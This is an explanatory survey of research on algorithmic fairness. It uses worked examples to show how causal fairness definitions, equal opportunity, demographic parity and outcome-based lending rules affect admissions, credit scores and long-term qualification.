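Some researchers define fairness in terms of cause and effect, such as what would have happened if an applicant had belonged to another group. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) studied several such definitions, using college admissions as their example.

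| Definition | What it requires of a college |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual equalised odds | Equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not |
| Conditional principal fairness | Equal admission rates across groups among similar applicants who would have the same result if admitted and the same result if rejected |
| Counterfactual fairness | The same chance of admission for an applicant as if their race, and everything their race affects, had been different |
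| Path-specific fairness | The same, but only for chosen effects of race, such as the effect of schooling on test scores |

They proved that policies meeting any of these definitions are almost always Pareto-dominated. This means the college could fill the same number of places using a different policy, and everyone who values graduation and does not object to diversity would prefer it.

Their simulated college has 100,000 applicants and room for half of them. A third belong to a target group with fewer educational opportunities. Opportunities affect how well prepared applicants are, and both affect test scores, which by the paper's equations average 51 in the target group and 60 in the other. The college sees only race and test score. It values each applicant at

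Pr(graduates if admitted) + λ × (1 if in the target group, otherwise 0)

where λ is the weight on diversity. The researchers set λ to 1/4, so a target-group applicant with a 50% chance of graduating counts as much as another applicant with a 75% chance. They then found the best policy under each definition. In every case, a different policy would have produced both more graduates and more students from the target group.

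Counterfactual fairness did worst, along with a version of path-specific fairness that blocks only the effect of schooling on test scores. Under either rule, the college has to hold a lottery in which every applicant has a 50% chance. If the highest chance any applicant had were 80%, counterfactual fairness would require this to equal that applicant's average chance over all the scores they might have had as a member of the other group. Nobody has more than an 80% chance, so the average can be 80% only if every one of those scores also gives an 80% chance. Any score is possible in the simulation, so everyone in the other group must have an 80% chance too. The same reasoning then applies in reverse, so all applicants must have the same chance. Since there are places for half of them, that chance is 50%.

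The lottery admits about 16,700 people from the target group. The college could admit the same number by taking the top-scoring half of each group, and more of its students would graduate. It could then replace a few of the weakest students admitted from the other group with the next-best applicants from the target group. That policy would still produce more graduates than the lottery, and a more diverse class.

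The lottery result has exceptions. If race changed everyone's score by the same fixed number of points, the college could satisfy the rule with two cut-offs that many points apart. If the college also knew applicants' ages, which race does not affect, it could select by age but still not by test score.

The general theorem assumes that people judging the policy rank applicants within a group in the same order and agree on who is worth admitting at all, though they may disagree about how much diversity matters. It also assumes that the values assigned to applicants are spread out, without large clusters of exact ties. "Almost always" has a technical meaning here. Exceptions exist, but they depend on coincidences that a slight change in the applicant pool would remove.

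Nilforoshan and colleagues' argument is easiest to follow for counterfactual equalised odds. An efficient policy has one cut-off for each group, so with two groups the college has two numbers to choose. Both are fixed once the college has to fill its places and admit future graduates at the same rate in each group. Admission rates among future non-graduates would then be equal only by coincidence. The same argument applies to ordinary equalised odds, which requires equal true positive and false positive rates. Demographic parity and equal opportunity each impose only one equality, so two cut-offs can satisfy either, and the theorem does not apply to them.

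How much the result matters depends on why someone wants a causal definition. If they want a better-educated or more diverse student body, the result is a serious objection, because they could have more of both. If they believe that race should never influence admission, whatever the consequences, the theorem doesn't cover their preferences, but they would still have to defend the lottery.

### When a constraint makes decisions more accurate

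The admissions example assumes that the college knows the true relationship between scores and graduation. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) prove that when the training data are biased against the disadvantaged group, equal opportunity can lead to the most accurate rule, even if the developer never measures or corrects the bias.

An invented employer has records of 180 past candidates in each of two groups, A and B. In both groups, the best possible rule selects 90 people, of whom 60 would succeed, and rejects 90, of whom 30 would have succeeded. The records for group B are correct, but those for group A are missing a random two thirds of the successes. The records of the people in A whom the best rule selects now include only 20 successes, alongside 30 failures. A model trained on these records will predict that even A's strongest candidates usually fail.

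| Rule | Errors in the records | Errors in reality | Satisfies equal opportunity in the records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule in both groups | 100 | 120 | Yes |
| Reject all of A, best rule in B | 90 | 150 | No |
| Reject everyone | 120 | 180 | Yes |

Without a constraint, the employer rejects all of group A, because that gives the fewest errors in the records. Equal opportunity rules this out unless the employer rejects all of group B too, which would add many more errors. So the employer returns to the best rule and makes 30 fewer actual mistakes.

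This works because the best rule still satisfies equal opportunity in the biased records. Group A's successes are missing at random, so the rule selects two thirds of those that remain, the same share as in group B. But the rule doesn't satisfy demographic parity in the records, because it selects only 50 of 120 people in group A, or 42%, compared with 50% in group B. To reach parity, the employer would have to select too many people from A.

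Blum and Stangl's theorem covers missing records, successes wrongly recorded as failures, and both at once. Let *r* be group A's share of the population and η the best rule's error rate. Let β₊ and β₋ be the shares of A's real successes and failures that stay in the data, and ν the share of the remaining successes that someone records as failures. Equal opportunity recovers the best rule if

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

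(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first condition ensures that the employer won't prefer to reject everyone, and the second that it won't prefer to accept everyone. Both are easier to meet when group B is large, because B's accurate records then count for more. If A makes up at most a third of the population and the best rule is wrong less than 25% of the time, both conditions hold no matter how severe the bias is.

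Other remedies work in fewer cases. Equalised odds works when successes are missing from the data but not when they are mislabelled as failures, because mislabelling makes the best rule appear to have more false positives in group A. Giving extra weight to A's recorded successes corrects either problem alone but can fail when both occur.

The theorem also assumes that both groups truly succeed at the same rate, that the best rule is equally accurate in both, and that the bias affects A's successes at random. The last assumption is easy to violate. For example, it fails when loan officers approve A's strongest applicants but reject everyone in its middle band. Equal opportunity then does nothing to correct a model that copies the officers' decisions.

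*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* later proved that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient, so in Blum and Stangl's setting equal opportunity fails whenever either inequality does not hold. It also showed that the best rule's error rate can vary from person to person, provided it stays below a fixed limit under one half and the groups still succeed equally often. Blum and Stangl had given only an example where demographic parity fails, and the paper worked out exactly when it recovers the best rule.

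For data of any form, the same paper proved recovery only for cases where the best rule already satisfies equal opportunity on the true data and also meets a robustness condition. When the gap between groups is real, the best rule often violates equal opportunity. Even with accurate records, the example bank's most accurate rule reaches 89% of repayers in group A and 95% in group B, so equal opportunity would make the bank abandon that rule.

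## How extra loans can lower a group's credit scores

When a borrower defaults, their credit score drops and their next loan becomes harder to get. A bank that lends to more people in a disadvantaged group may therefore leave the group worse off, even if it still accepts everyone it would have accepted before. Liu and colleagues worked out when this happens, using a model of one round of lending that many later researchers have reused.

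### Two break-even points

Every applicant in the model has a credit score. π(*x*) is the share of a group with score *x*, and ρ(*x*) is the probability that someone with that score repays. A larger share of group A has low scores, so π differs between the groups. ρ is the same in both, so a score of 600, for example, predicts the same chance of repaying in either group.

The bank gains *u*₊ if the borrower repays and loses money, a negative amount *u*₋, if the borrower defaults. Its expected profit on a loan is

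*u*(*x*) = *u*₊ρ(*x*) + *u*₋(1 − ρ(*x*))

The borrower's credit score also changes, rising by *c*₊ after repayment and falling after a default. The expected change is

Δ(*x*) = *c*₊ρ(*x*) + *c*₋(1 − ρ(*x*))

In their test on credit data, Liu and colleagues assumed that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points (*c*₊) and defaulting lowers it by 150 (*c*₋). The expected change in score is then Δ(*x*) = 225ρ(*x*) − 150, so a loan raises the borrower's score on average only if the chance of repaying, ρ(*x*), is above two thirds. They also considered a bank that loses four times as much on a default as it gains from a repaid loan. If it loses $400 on a default and gains $100 from a repaid loan, it expects to make 500ρ(*x*) − 400 dollars per loan, so it lends only to people whose chance of repaying is above 80%.

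Someone with a 75% chance of repaying falls between the two break-even points. A loan would raise their score on average, but the bank expects to lose money on it. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) calls such people "investment candidates". These are the people compensation can help. When the chance of repaying is below two thirds, a loan is expected to lose the bank money and lower the borrower's score.

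### The outcome curve

To get from one borrower to a whole group, Liu and colleagues add up the expected changes:

Δμ = Σ π(*x*) τ(*x*) Δ(*x*)

Here τ(*x*) is the share of applicants with score *x* who get a loan, and Δμ is the change in the group's mean score. People who are refused keep their old score, so they add nothing to the sum.

Take 100 people in group A, with these invented numbers:

| Chance of repaying | People | Bank's expected profit per loan | Expected score change per loan |
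|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | +$50 | +52.5 |
| 75% | 20 | −$25 | +18.75 |
| 60% | 30 | −$100 | −15 |
| 40% | 30 | −$200 | −60 |

The bank lends first to the people most likely to repay. Its first 20 loans raise the group's mean score by 20 × 52.5 / 100 = 10.5 points, and the next 20 add another 3.75. Every loan after that lowers the mean. Liu and colleagues plot the change in the mean against the selection rate and call this the outcome curve. Its slope never increases, because no new borrower is more likely to repay than the one before.

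| Loans per 100 people | Change in mean score | Outcome for group A |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +10.5 | Unconstrained policy |
| 40 | +14.25 | Improvement, and the peak of the curve |
| 70 | +9.75 | Relative harm |
| 90 | −2.25 | Active harm |

Active harm means that the group's mean score falls. Relative harm means that its mean score ends up lower than it would have under the unconstrained policy, which here would have raised it by 10.5 points. The curve falls back to 10.5 at a selection rate of 65% and reaches zero at about 86%. Between those rates, the mean score still rises, so a regulator who compared only the scores before and after would count 70 loans, for example, as a success despite the relative harm.

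There can be little room for extra loans to improve a group's scores. The bank in the earlier examples, which made $300 on a repaid loan and lost $700 on a default, already lent to anyone with more than a 70% chance of repaying, so only people with a chance between 67% and 70% could gain from a more generous rule. Demographic parity instead added 20 borrowers with a 60% chance. With Liu and colleagues' score changes, that reduces the group's gain from 15.75 points to 12.75, which is relative harm.

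### What each rule can do

In this model, the unconstrained policy never causes active harm as long as every loan the bank profits from also raises the borrower's expected score. The example meets this condition because a default costs the bank four times what it earns from a repayment, but lowers the borrower's score by only twice as much as a repayment raises it. Liu and colleagues consider the condition realistic because a bank loses the money it lent when a borrower defaults but earns only interest when one repays.

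Some lenders may not fit this description. A lender that charged enough to gain as much from a repaid loan as it lost on a default would profit, on average, from lending to anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying. That includes people with a 60% chance, whose scores would fall on average. Jabbari and Wang call such borrowers "extractive candidates". Even when the condition holds, it rules out only active harm, and a bank can still refuse people whom a loan would help. The unconstrained bank in the example stops at 20 loans and refuses another 20 people who would have gained.

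Demographic parity can put the group almost anywhere on the curve. Suppose that in group B, 90 of every 100 people have a 90% chance of repaying and the other ten have a 40% chance. Without a constraint, the bank lends to 90% of group B and 20% of group A. Demographic parity forces it to choose one rate for both, and the most profitable choice depends on how large the groups are:

| Group A's share of applicants | Selection rate in both groups | Change in A's mean score | Outcome for group A |
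|---|---|---|---|
| Above two thirds | 20% | +10.5 | Same as unconstrained |
| One third to two thirds | 40% | +14.25 | Improvement |
| One fifth to one third | 70% | +9.75 | Relative harm |
| Below one fifth | 90% | −2.25 | Active harm |

For example, a bank might have 100 applicants from group A and 900 from group B, and already lend to 70% of each group. Raising both shares by one percentage point would add one loan in group A, with an expected loss of $200, and nine in group B, with an expected gain of $450. The bank would therefore keep raising them until it lent to 90% of each group. If each group had 500 applicants, the same increase would add five loans in each, with an expected loss of $1,000 in group A and an expected gain of $250 in group B, so the bank would stop much earlier.

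In general, the bank raises the shared selection rate β for as long as

*g*_A *u*_A(β) + *g*_B *u*_B(β) > 0

where *g* is each group's share of applicants and *u*(β) is the expected profit on the next applicant in line in that group. When *g*_A is small, losses in group A hardly affect the total. The bank would rather make bad loans to a few people in group A than give up good loans to many people in group B.

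This is why small groups are most at risk. Liu and colleagues proved that if lending to group A at group B's unconstrained rate would lower A's mean score, demographic parity causes active harm whenever A's share of the population is small enough. In the example, a large group A faces no such danger, but if it makes up more than two thirds of applicants, it gains nothing from the rule either, because the bank only cuts group B's loans (levelling down).

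Developers can replace the strict parity requirement with a penalty for the difference in selection rates. As they raise the penalty, the bank moves from the unconstrained policy towards full parity. If group A makes up 15% of applicants in the example, its selection rate rises from 20% to 40%, then 70% and finally 90%. A mild penalty could take group A to the peak of its curve in cases where strict parity would cause active harm, but a developer who doesn't know the curve can't tell how large to make the penalty.

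Equal opportunity can cause active harm in the same way. In the example, the unconstrained bank lends to 95% of the people who would repay in group B but only 29% in group A. If group A makes up less than about 13% of applicants, the cheapest way for the bank to equalise these rates is to raise group A's to 95%. That takes about 93 loans per 100 people in group A, slightly more than under demographic parity, and lowers the group's mean score by 3.8 points. When group A's share is between 13% and 20%, equal opportunity leads to 70 loans per 100 people and demographic parity to 90.

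So neither rule is safer in every case, but Liu and colleagues identified conditions under which equal opportunity is. The two groups' score distributions must have the same shape, with A's shifted lower, and the chance of repaying must rise in a straight line with the score. Lending to everyone in group A with an above-average score must also raise the group's mean score. Then equal opportunity raises A's mean score whenever demographic parity does, and for some group sizes it raises it while demographic parity lowers it.

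Equal opportunity has another risk, which is that the bank may lend less to group A than it would with no rule at all. Demographic parity never does this as long as the unconstrained bank selects a larger share of group B. An example adapted from the paper, with 100 people in each group and a bank that breaks even at two thirds, shows how it happens:

| | Good applicants (83% chance) | Other applicants | Repayers the bank reaches |
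|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 20, with a 17% chance | 95% |
| Group B | 90 | 10, with a 50% chance | 94% |

The bank lends only to the good applicants. Group A gets fewer loans, but the people the bank refuses there would seldom repay, so group A is slightly ahead under equal opportunity, which compares the shares of would-be repayers who get loans. The cheapest way for the bank to equalise these shares is to refuse one or two of A's good applicants. Their scores would probably have risen with loans, so the group suffers relative harm from too few loans. The cause is inequality within group A, which also explains why the bank in Ben-Porat and colleagues' example refused four reliable borrowers.

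### The test on credit scores

Liu and colleagues then applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, the same sample that Hardt and colleagues had used. They compared Black people with white non-Hispanic people. Some of what they needed came from data, and they had to assume the rest:

| Taken from data | Assumed |
|---|---|
| How scores between 300 and 850 are spread within each group | A repaid loan adds 75 points and a default costs 150 |
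| How often people with each score fell at least 90 days behind on a debt over the next 18 to 24 months | The same rates apply to the bank's new loans |
| The groups' relative sizes in the national population, 18% and 82% | The bank loses either 4 or 10 times what it gains |
| | Refusal leaves a person's score unchanged |

When the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, demographic parity led it to lend to so many Black applicants that their mean credit score fell, an outcome called active harm. Equal opportunity changed their mean score about as much as the unconstrained policy did, and neither lowered it. When the bank lost ten times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, none of the three policies caused active harm.

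Parity does less damage when defaults cost the bank more. At a ratio of 10, the bank lends only to people with at least a 91% chance of repaying. It approves fewer white applicants, so parity requires a lower approval rate for the other group. The bank also refuses more people who would gain from a loan. These are people with a 67% to 91% chance of repaying, compared with 67% to 80% at the lower ratio. Liu and colleagues therefore expect fairness rules to do better where profit is less aligned with what helps borrowers.

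The harm thus depends on a ratio that the researchers chose. The short version that Liu and colleagues published in 2019 reports only the ratio of 4, at which the harm occurs. The harm also depends on the group sizes. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses the same credit data but sets the Black share at 12%, the figure in its sample. A smaller share gives the bank even less reason to limit loans to Black applicants under demographic parity.

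This was a simulation that started from real credit scores. No bank applied demographic parity to these people, and nobody recorded what happened to their scores afterwards. Liu published the code for the calculations in *delayedimpact*, so anyone can rerun them with different values.

### How the assumptions affect the result

The table below shows how much those values matter by repeating the 100-person example with two invented changes. The first reduces the penalty for a default from 150 points to 75. The second keeps the 150-point penalty but subtracts 20 points from the score of each person the bank refuses.

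| Loans per 100 people | Original values | Default costs 75 | Refusal costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (unconstrained) | +10.5 | +12 | −5.5 |
| 40 | +14.25 | +19.5 | +2.25 |
| 70 | +9.75 | +24 | +3.75 |
| 90 | −2.25 | +21 | −4.25 |

With the smaller penalty, 90 loans leave the group nine points better off than the unconstrained policy does. The same rule, applied to the same applicants, caused active harm under the larger penalty.

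The last column concerns the assumption that refusal is harmless. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a refused application can lower someone's credit score, but say the effect is small compared with that of a default. They add that their model does account for wrongful refusals, and they expect the gap between the two groups to grow if the bank wrongly refuses a larger share of one group than of the other. In *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019) object that going without a loan may cause further financial trouble, and that the model counts no loss when a bank refuses someone who would have repaid.

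Liu and colleagues' framework can include such a loss by comparing what happens to the same person with and without a loan. If being refused lowers a person's score by 20 points, a loan is the better option for anyone with more than about a 58% chance of repaying. The unconstrained policy then causes active harm itself, and making ninety loans still lowers the group's mean score, but by less.

A penalty of 20 points may be too high for a refused loan, but refusal can matter much more in other fields, such as medical treatment, an example given by Valdrighi and colleagues. If a failed treatment leaves a patient no worse off, while an untreated patient deteriorates, then treating more people cannot cause the kind of harm that extra lending does.

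Liu and colleagues model only one round of lending. They reason that a system's designers usually know when they will next review it, and that over longer periods the wider economy may matter more than the bank's decisions. Valdrighi and colleagues instead let the same people return to the same bank once their scores have changed. Lending to someone just below the break-even point costs the bank very little the first time. If they repay, their score rises and the bank profits from their next loan. If they default, the bank refuses them next time and loses nothing more.

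A slightly lower cut-off for group A can therefore benefit the bank too. It can also raise the group's scores when the bank's break-even point is higher than the borrowers', as it is here (80% against two thirds). In Valdrighi and colleagues' runs on the 2003 scores, a very small weight on fairness was never the best choice when the bank cared about profit, because some larger weight did at least as well on both profit and fairness, and better on one of them.

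That result has limits. If the rule also lets the bank cut loans to group B, the bank's gains in group A have to outweigh its losses in group B. And if the bank measures success by accuracy instead of profit, it can gain from defaults, because people whose scores have collapsed are easier to classify correctly. Models with many rounds add further effects, which do not all work in the same direction.

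Liu and colleagues also assume that the bank knows every applicant's true chance of repaying, but Creager and colleagues note that a real bank sees repayment only among people it lent to. A bank that has always maximised profit has little data on low scorers, the people compensation would reach. Statistical methods that adjust for this missing data reduced the error in Creager and colleagues' simulations, but they work only if the bank's past decisions were partly random.

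Creager and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong repayment figures. They assumed both groups had the same repayment rate at each score, although the true rates differed, and applied an equal opportunity policy over several rounds. The error hardly changed the bank's expected profit but affected the groups' expected scores much more, so a bank that tracks only its profits could miss an error that matters a great deal to its borrowers.

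### When scores understate a group's ability

One kind of error makes fairness rules more likely to help. Suppose group A's records understate everyone's chance of repaying by ten or twelve percentage points, without changing their order:

| True chance | Recorded chance | Bank's expected profit per loan, judging by the records |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | −$10 |
| 75% | 65% | −$75 |
| 60% | 50% | −$150 |
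| 40% | 30% | −$250 |

The unconstrained bank now refuses all 100 people, so the group's mean score does not change. Any selection rate up to about 86% would leave the group with a higher mean score than the unconstrained bank does. With accurate records, only rates between 20% and 65% did so.

The bank is also less likely to lend too much. It expects to lose $250 on each of the riskiest borrowers instead of $200, so demographic parity now causes active harm only if group A makes up less than a sixth of applicants, down from a fifth. Liu and colleagues proved that when a group's scores are systematically too low, the bank lends less to that group both without a constraint and under demographic parity. The same holds for equal opportunity under an extra condition on the errors.

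This supports the case for compensation when the gap comes from mismeasurement, but raising scores that are already accurate can hurt the group by overstating how likely its members are to repay. Creager and colleagues simulated a credit bureau that raised all scores below 600 to 600. Where the bank's cut-off for Black applicants was below 600, it lent to people who now met the cut-off but were unlikely to repay, and the group's average outcome got worse.

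### Maximising the group's own outcome

If the aim is to help group A, the bank could pursue that directly instead of equalising rates and hoping for the best. Liu and colleagues propose that it maximise the change in A's mean score while giving up no more than a fixed amount of profit, δ:

maximise Δμ_A, subject to (maximum profit − actual profit) < δ

The solution is a single cut-off for group A, which the bank lowers until it has spent the budget or reached the peak of the outcome curve.

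In the example, the peak is at 40 loans. To get there from the unconstrained policy, the bank would have to lend to 20 more people, each with a 75% chance of repaying, at an expected loss of $25 per loan, or $500 in all. With a budget of $200, it could make eight of these loans and raise the group's mean score by 12 points.

| Policy | Loans to A | Profit given up per 100 people in A | Change in A's mean score |
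|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 20 | $0 | +10.5 |
| Outcome-based, $200 budget | 28 | $200 | +12 |
| Outcome-based, $500 budget | 40 | $500 | +14.25 |
| Demographic parity, if A is below a fifth of applicants | 90 | $7,500 | −2.25 |

The outcome-based policy helps group A more than demographic parity does, at a fifteenth of the cost. A larger budget would not change the result, because the bank stops lending at the peak.

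The policy doesn't depend on group B, so it doesn't guarantee any kind of equality. In the example, the bank would lend to 40% of group A and 90% of group B. Someone who judges a rule by its effects could accept that, but not someone who thinks equal selection rates matter in themselves. An average also doesn't show individual losses. Five of the 20 extra borrowers would default and lose 150 points each. Liu and colleagues leave such individual outcomes to future work.

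Jabbari and Wang's alternative aims for equal outcomes instead of equal loans. It requires the two groups' mean scores to be within a set distance of each other after lending. With a single round of lending, a strict limit can in the worst case cost the bank nearly all its profit, even when the groups start out almost identical. Jabbari and Wang find that the cost is much lower over many rounds. Liu and colleagues' budget limits the cost from the start but doesn't determine how much of the gap between the groups will remain.

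The outcome-based policy also depends on good predictions of how a loan affects a borrower. If a default lowers a borrower's score by 75 points, the peak is at 70 loans, and a bank relying on the original values would stop 30 loans too early. If a default lowers it by 300 points, borrowers with a 75% chance of repaying lose 18.75 points on average, so the best policy for group A is the unconstrained one. To know which case applies, a bank would need evidence about borrowers near its cut-off, for example from field studies.

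## Models and simulations of repeated decisions

Banks, employers and universities make the same kinds of decisions year after year, and people respond to those decisions. In the cycle that Eidelson described, for example, workers who expect rejection acquire fewer skills, which confirms employers' low opinion of them. The one-round lending model omits such responses. When researchers include them, the same fairness rule can close a gap permanently in one model and keep it open in another. These theorems and simulations can show that an effect is possible and how it would arise, but not how often it happens.

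### When a lower standard weakens the incentive to learn

Economists studied this problem long before computer scientists did. In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) asked whether affirmative action could eventually make itself unnecessary by changing what employers believe. In their model, two groups of workers have the same abilities, and employers want to give a demanding job to anyone qualified for it. Workers become qualified by training, which costs some people more than others. Employers see each worker's group and test result, but not whether the worker has trained.

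One version of the model has a test with three possible results. The numbers here are invented but meet its conditions:

| Test result | Trained worker | Untrained worker |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 70% | 0% |
| Unclear | 30% | 20% |
| Fail | 0% | 80% |

The job is worth $90,000 to a worker, and workers' training costs are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000. An employer loses three times as much on an untrained worker as it gains on a trained one, so it wants to be at least 75% sure that a worker is trained before giving them the job.

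Suppose employers hire only people who pass. Training then raises a worker's chance of getting the job from zero to 70%, which is worth $63,000, so 63% of workers train. Among those with unclear results, 72% are trained, which is too few to justify hiring them. If employers also accept unclear results, training raises a worker's chance from 20% to 100%, which is worth $72,000, so 72% train. The trained share of those with unclear results rises to 79%, which is enough to justify hiring them.

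Because each belief is self-fulfilling, employers can have good evidence for thinking badly of group A and well of group B, even though the groups started out identical. No single employer can break the cycle by being more generous, because workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet.

The government then requires equal selection rates. Employers have been giving the job to 78% of group B and 44% of group A. If group A makes up less than about 5.5% of workers, the cheapest way to comply is to raise A's rate and leave B's alone. Accepting everyone in A with an unclear result raises the group's rate only to 70%, so employers also have to accept about a quarter of those who fail. Training is worth less to people who might get the job even if they fail, so the share of group A that trains drops to 54%. Employers must then accept more people who fail, and the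 share who train falls to 44%, then 36%, and eventually 28%.

| | Trained | Get the job |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, no rule | 63% | 44% |
| Group A, equal selection rates | 28% | 78% |
| Group B, with or without the rule | 72% | 78% |

An outcome in which 72% of both groups train is also possible, but the slightest doubt about group A would set off the same decline. Coate and Loury call the result of this decline a "patronizing equilibrium". Group A holds far more of the good jobs than before, but fewer of its members have the skills, employers think worse of it, and that gain would disappear if the government dropped the rule.

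This doesn't always happen. Raising a standard makes the job harder to get, but it can also lead more people to train. If the first effect is always larger, a higher standard always lowers the selection rate, so employers can equalise the rates only by using the same standard for both groups. Workers in both groups then have the same reason to train, and the stereotype disappears. As a rough guide, Coate and Loury expect this when the test is a weak measure of skill, or when training is a poor investment for the average worker even under the standard that most encourages it. Neither condition holds in the example, where failing the test proves that someone hasn't trained, and training can be worth $72,000 against an average cost of $50,000.

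The effect of lowering a standard also depends on how strict it already is. If it is so strict that few people think training is worth the trouble, lowering it encourages more people to train, but if it is already lenient, lowering it further lets them succeed without training. Coate and Loury apply the same reasoning to a real gap, such as one caused by worse schools that make training harder for group A. A modest preference for A then narrows the gap in skills if the standards for both groups start out strict, and widens it if they start out lenient.

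Coate and Loury prefer to pay the workers. In the example, a $10,000 bonus for each member of group A who gets the job would raise the value of training to $70,000 and the share who train to 70%. Of those with unclear results, 78% would now be trained, so employers would start accepting them, which would make training even more attractive. After the bonus ended, 72% would still train, the same share as in group B. Paying employers to hire from group A works less well, because they may respond by lowering their standards, as they do under a quota. But if employers refuse everyone in group A, no bonus will persuade anyone to train, and a quota may be the only way to start.

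In Coate and Loury's model, making employers use one standard for everybody would work, but they rule it out because a regulator can't see everything an employer relied on. That obstacle may be smaller for an automated system that keeps a record of its inputs and cut-offs. *Affirmative Action and Stereotypes in Higher Education Admissions* uses a later model to show that when stereotypes result from social inequality, they can survive group-blind admissions. Eliminating them would require a higher standard for disadvantaged students, which few people who worry about stereotypes would want. A school that wants group-blind admissions therefore needs a further reason for them, such as equal representation.

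### A temporary rule with lasting effects

In *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, Hu and Chen (2017) reach a more hopeful conclusion by dividing hiring into two stages. Demographic parity applies only to entry-level jobs. Workers later move into a permanent market with no fairness rule, where firms want only people with a consistent record of good work.

The two groups again have equal ability, but education costs group A more. In this model the cost depends on a group's reputation, meaning the share of all its members who have recently done good work. Parity lets more people from group A into entry-level jobs. As they do well, the group's reputation rises, education becomes cheaper for the next generation, and more of its members qualify.

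Hu and Chen prove that under the rule the gap between the groups' shares of good workers keeps shrinking:

gap in the next period ≤ *k* × gap now, where *k* is below 1

If *k* were 0.8, for example, a gap of 20 percentage points would fall to 16, then 12.8, and below one point after 14 periods. The proof doesn't establish how large *k* is, so equality could take generations. As the groups converge, the entry standards that firms set for them also converge, until the rule makes no difference and the government can drop it.

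Lower entry standards discouraged effort in Coate and Loury's model, but two assumptions prevent that here. Entry-level employers can see how much each worker has invested in education, so nobody gets in without meeting the standard for their group. Standards in the permanent market also stay strict, so a worker who gets in still has to perform. In Coate and Loury's model, workers could fail the test and still get the well-paid job.

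Under hiring parity, someone in group B loses an entry-level job for each one that group A gains. Hu and Chen prove that nobody ends up worse off in the long run if firms would hire more skilled workers than they can find. Group-blind hiring shuts out able people in group A, and the members of group B who lose their places under parity would not have met the permanent market's standard anyway. When firms have enough skilled workers, extra ones push wages down, and the proof no longer applies.

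The rule works because Hu and Chen assume that a better group reputation always makes education cheaper. They cite research on unequal access to education in support, but don't estimate how strong the effect is. They also acknowledge that other measures, such as subsidies for childhood education, might lead to the same equality, and that outcomes may not be fair before it is reached. Liu and colleagues describe their own framework as complementary to models of this kind, which allow more specific conclusions about a single field.

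Another encouraging result comes from a model by Elisa Celis and colleagues of the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to consider at least one candidate from an under-represented group. In the model, as described in the survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a selection panel underrates every candidate from one group by a constant factor, so it overlooks some of the best people. The rule gradually increases hiring from that group without reducing the overall quality of those hired.

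### Whether acceptance helps people qualify

Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, built a model in which acceptance can either help or discourage. Everyone is either qualified or unqualified, for instance able or unable to repay a loan. The bank can't see which, but it sees a feature such as a credit score and knows how likely people with that score are to be qualified. After each decision, people may gain or lose their qualification. Each group has four transition probabilities:

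*T*(*y*, *d*) = Pr(qualified next round | status *y* now, decision *d*)

Here *y* is 1 for a qualified person and 0 for an unqualified one, and *d* is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Each probability combines people's willingness to make an effort, how difficult or expensive that effort is for them, and how much support their community gives. Zhang and colleagues don't model these causes separately. The groups can have different probabilities. For example, after a rejection, a student from a rich family may find it easier to improve a test score than one from a poor family.

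If α is the share of a group that is qualified, the share in the next round is

α(next) = *g*₀(1 − α) + *g*₁α

where *g*₀ is the average chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified and *g*₁ the average chance that a qualified person stays so. Both depend on whom the bank accepts. The group is in equilibrium when α stops changing, which happens at

α = *g*₀ / (1 − *g*₁ + *g*₀)

Zhang and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium exists for the groups if every transition probability is strictly between zero and one and the cut-offs change smoothly with the share of qualified people in each group. There is only one equilibrium if decisions have a small enough effect on people.

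Acceptance may help people qualify, because it gives them resources or confidence. Zhang and colleagues call this the "leg-up" effect. It may also make them complacent, which they call "lack of motivation". These invented probabilities illustrate the two cases:

| | If accepted | If rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Leg-up: unqualified person becomes qualified | 30% | 10% |
| Leg-up: qualified person stays qualified | 90% | 70% |
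| Lack of motivation: unqualified person becomes qualified | 10% | 30% |
| Lack of motivation: qualified person stays qualified | 70% | 90% |

In one example, a strict bank accepts half of a group's qualified people and 10% of its unqualified people. With the leg-up probabilities, 12% of unqualified people become qualified each round and 20% of qualified people become unqualified, so the qualified share reaches equilibrium at 37.5%. A more lenient bank that accepts 70% of qualified people and 30% of unqualified people raises the equilibrium to 50%. With the lack-of-motivation probabilities, the same change lowers it from 58% to 50%.

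In the full model, the bank also adjusts its cut-offs each round as the groups change. Zhang and colleagues' main theorem covers groups that differ only in their transition probabilities, so qualified people have the same score distribution in both groups, as do unqualified people. If the leg-up effect dominates, demographic parity and equal opportunity each narrow the long-run gap in qualification or leave it unchanged. If lack of motivation dominates, neither rule narrows the gap and either may widen it. The group that starts out disadvantaged never overtakes the other. The theorem assumes a single equilibrium and that the same effect dominates in both groups, for qualified and unqualified people alike.

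The cut-offs show where the change comes from. Under demographic parity, the most profitable ones satisfy

*p*_A γ_A + *p*_B γ_B = break-even chance

where *p* is each group's share of the population and γ is the chance that someone exactly at the group's cut-off is qualified. The bank in the earlier examples breaks even at 70%. If group A is a fifth of the population, the bank might accept people in A with at least a 50% chance and people in B with at least a 75% chance, because 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 75 = 70. The smaller group's cut-off moves further, as in Liu and colleagues' model. But group B's cut-off rises as well, so some of its members lose a loan that would have helped them qualify. Part of the narrowing under the leg-up effect therefore comes from a decline in group B.

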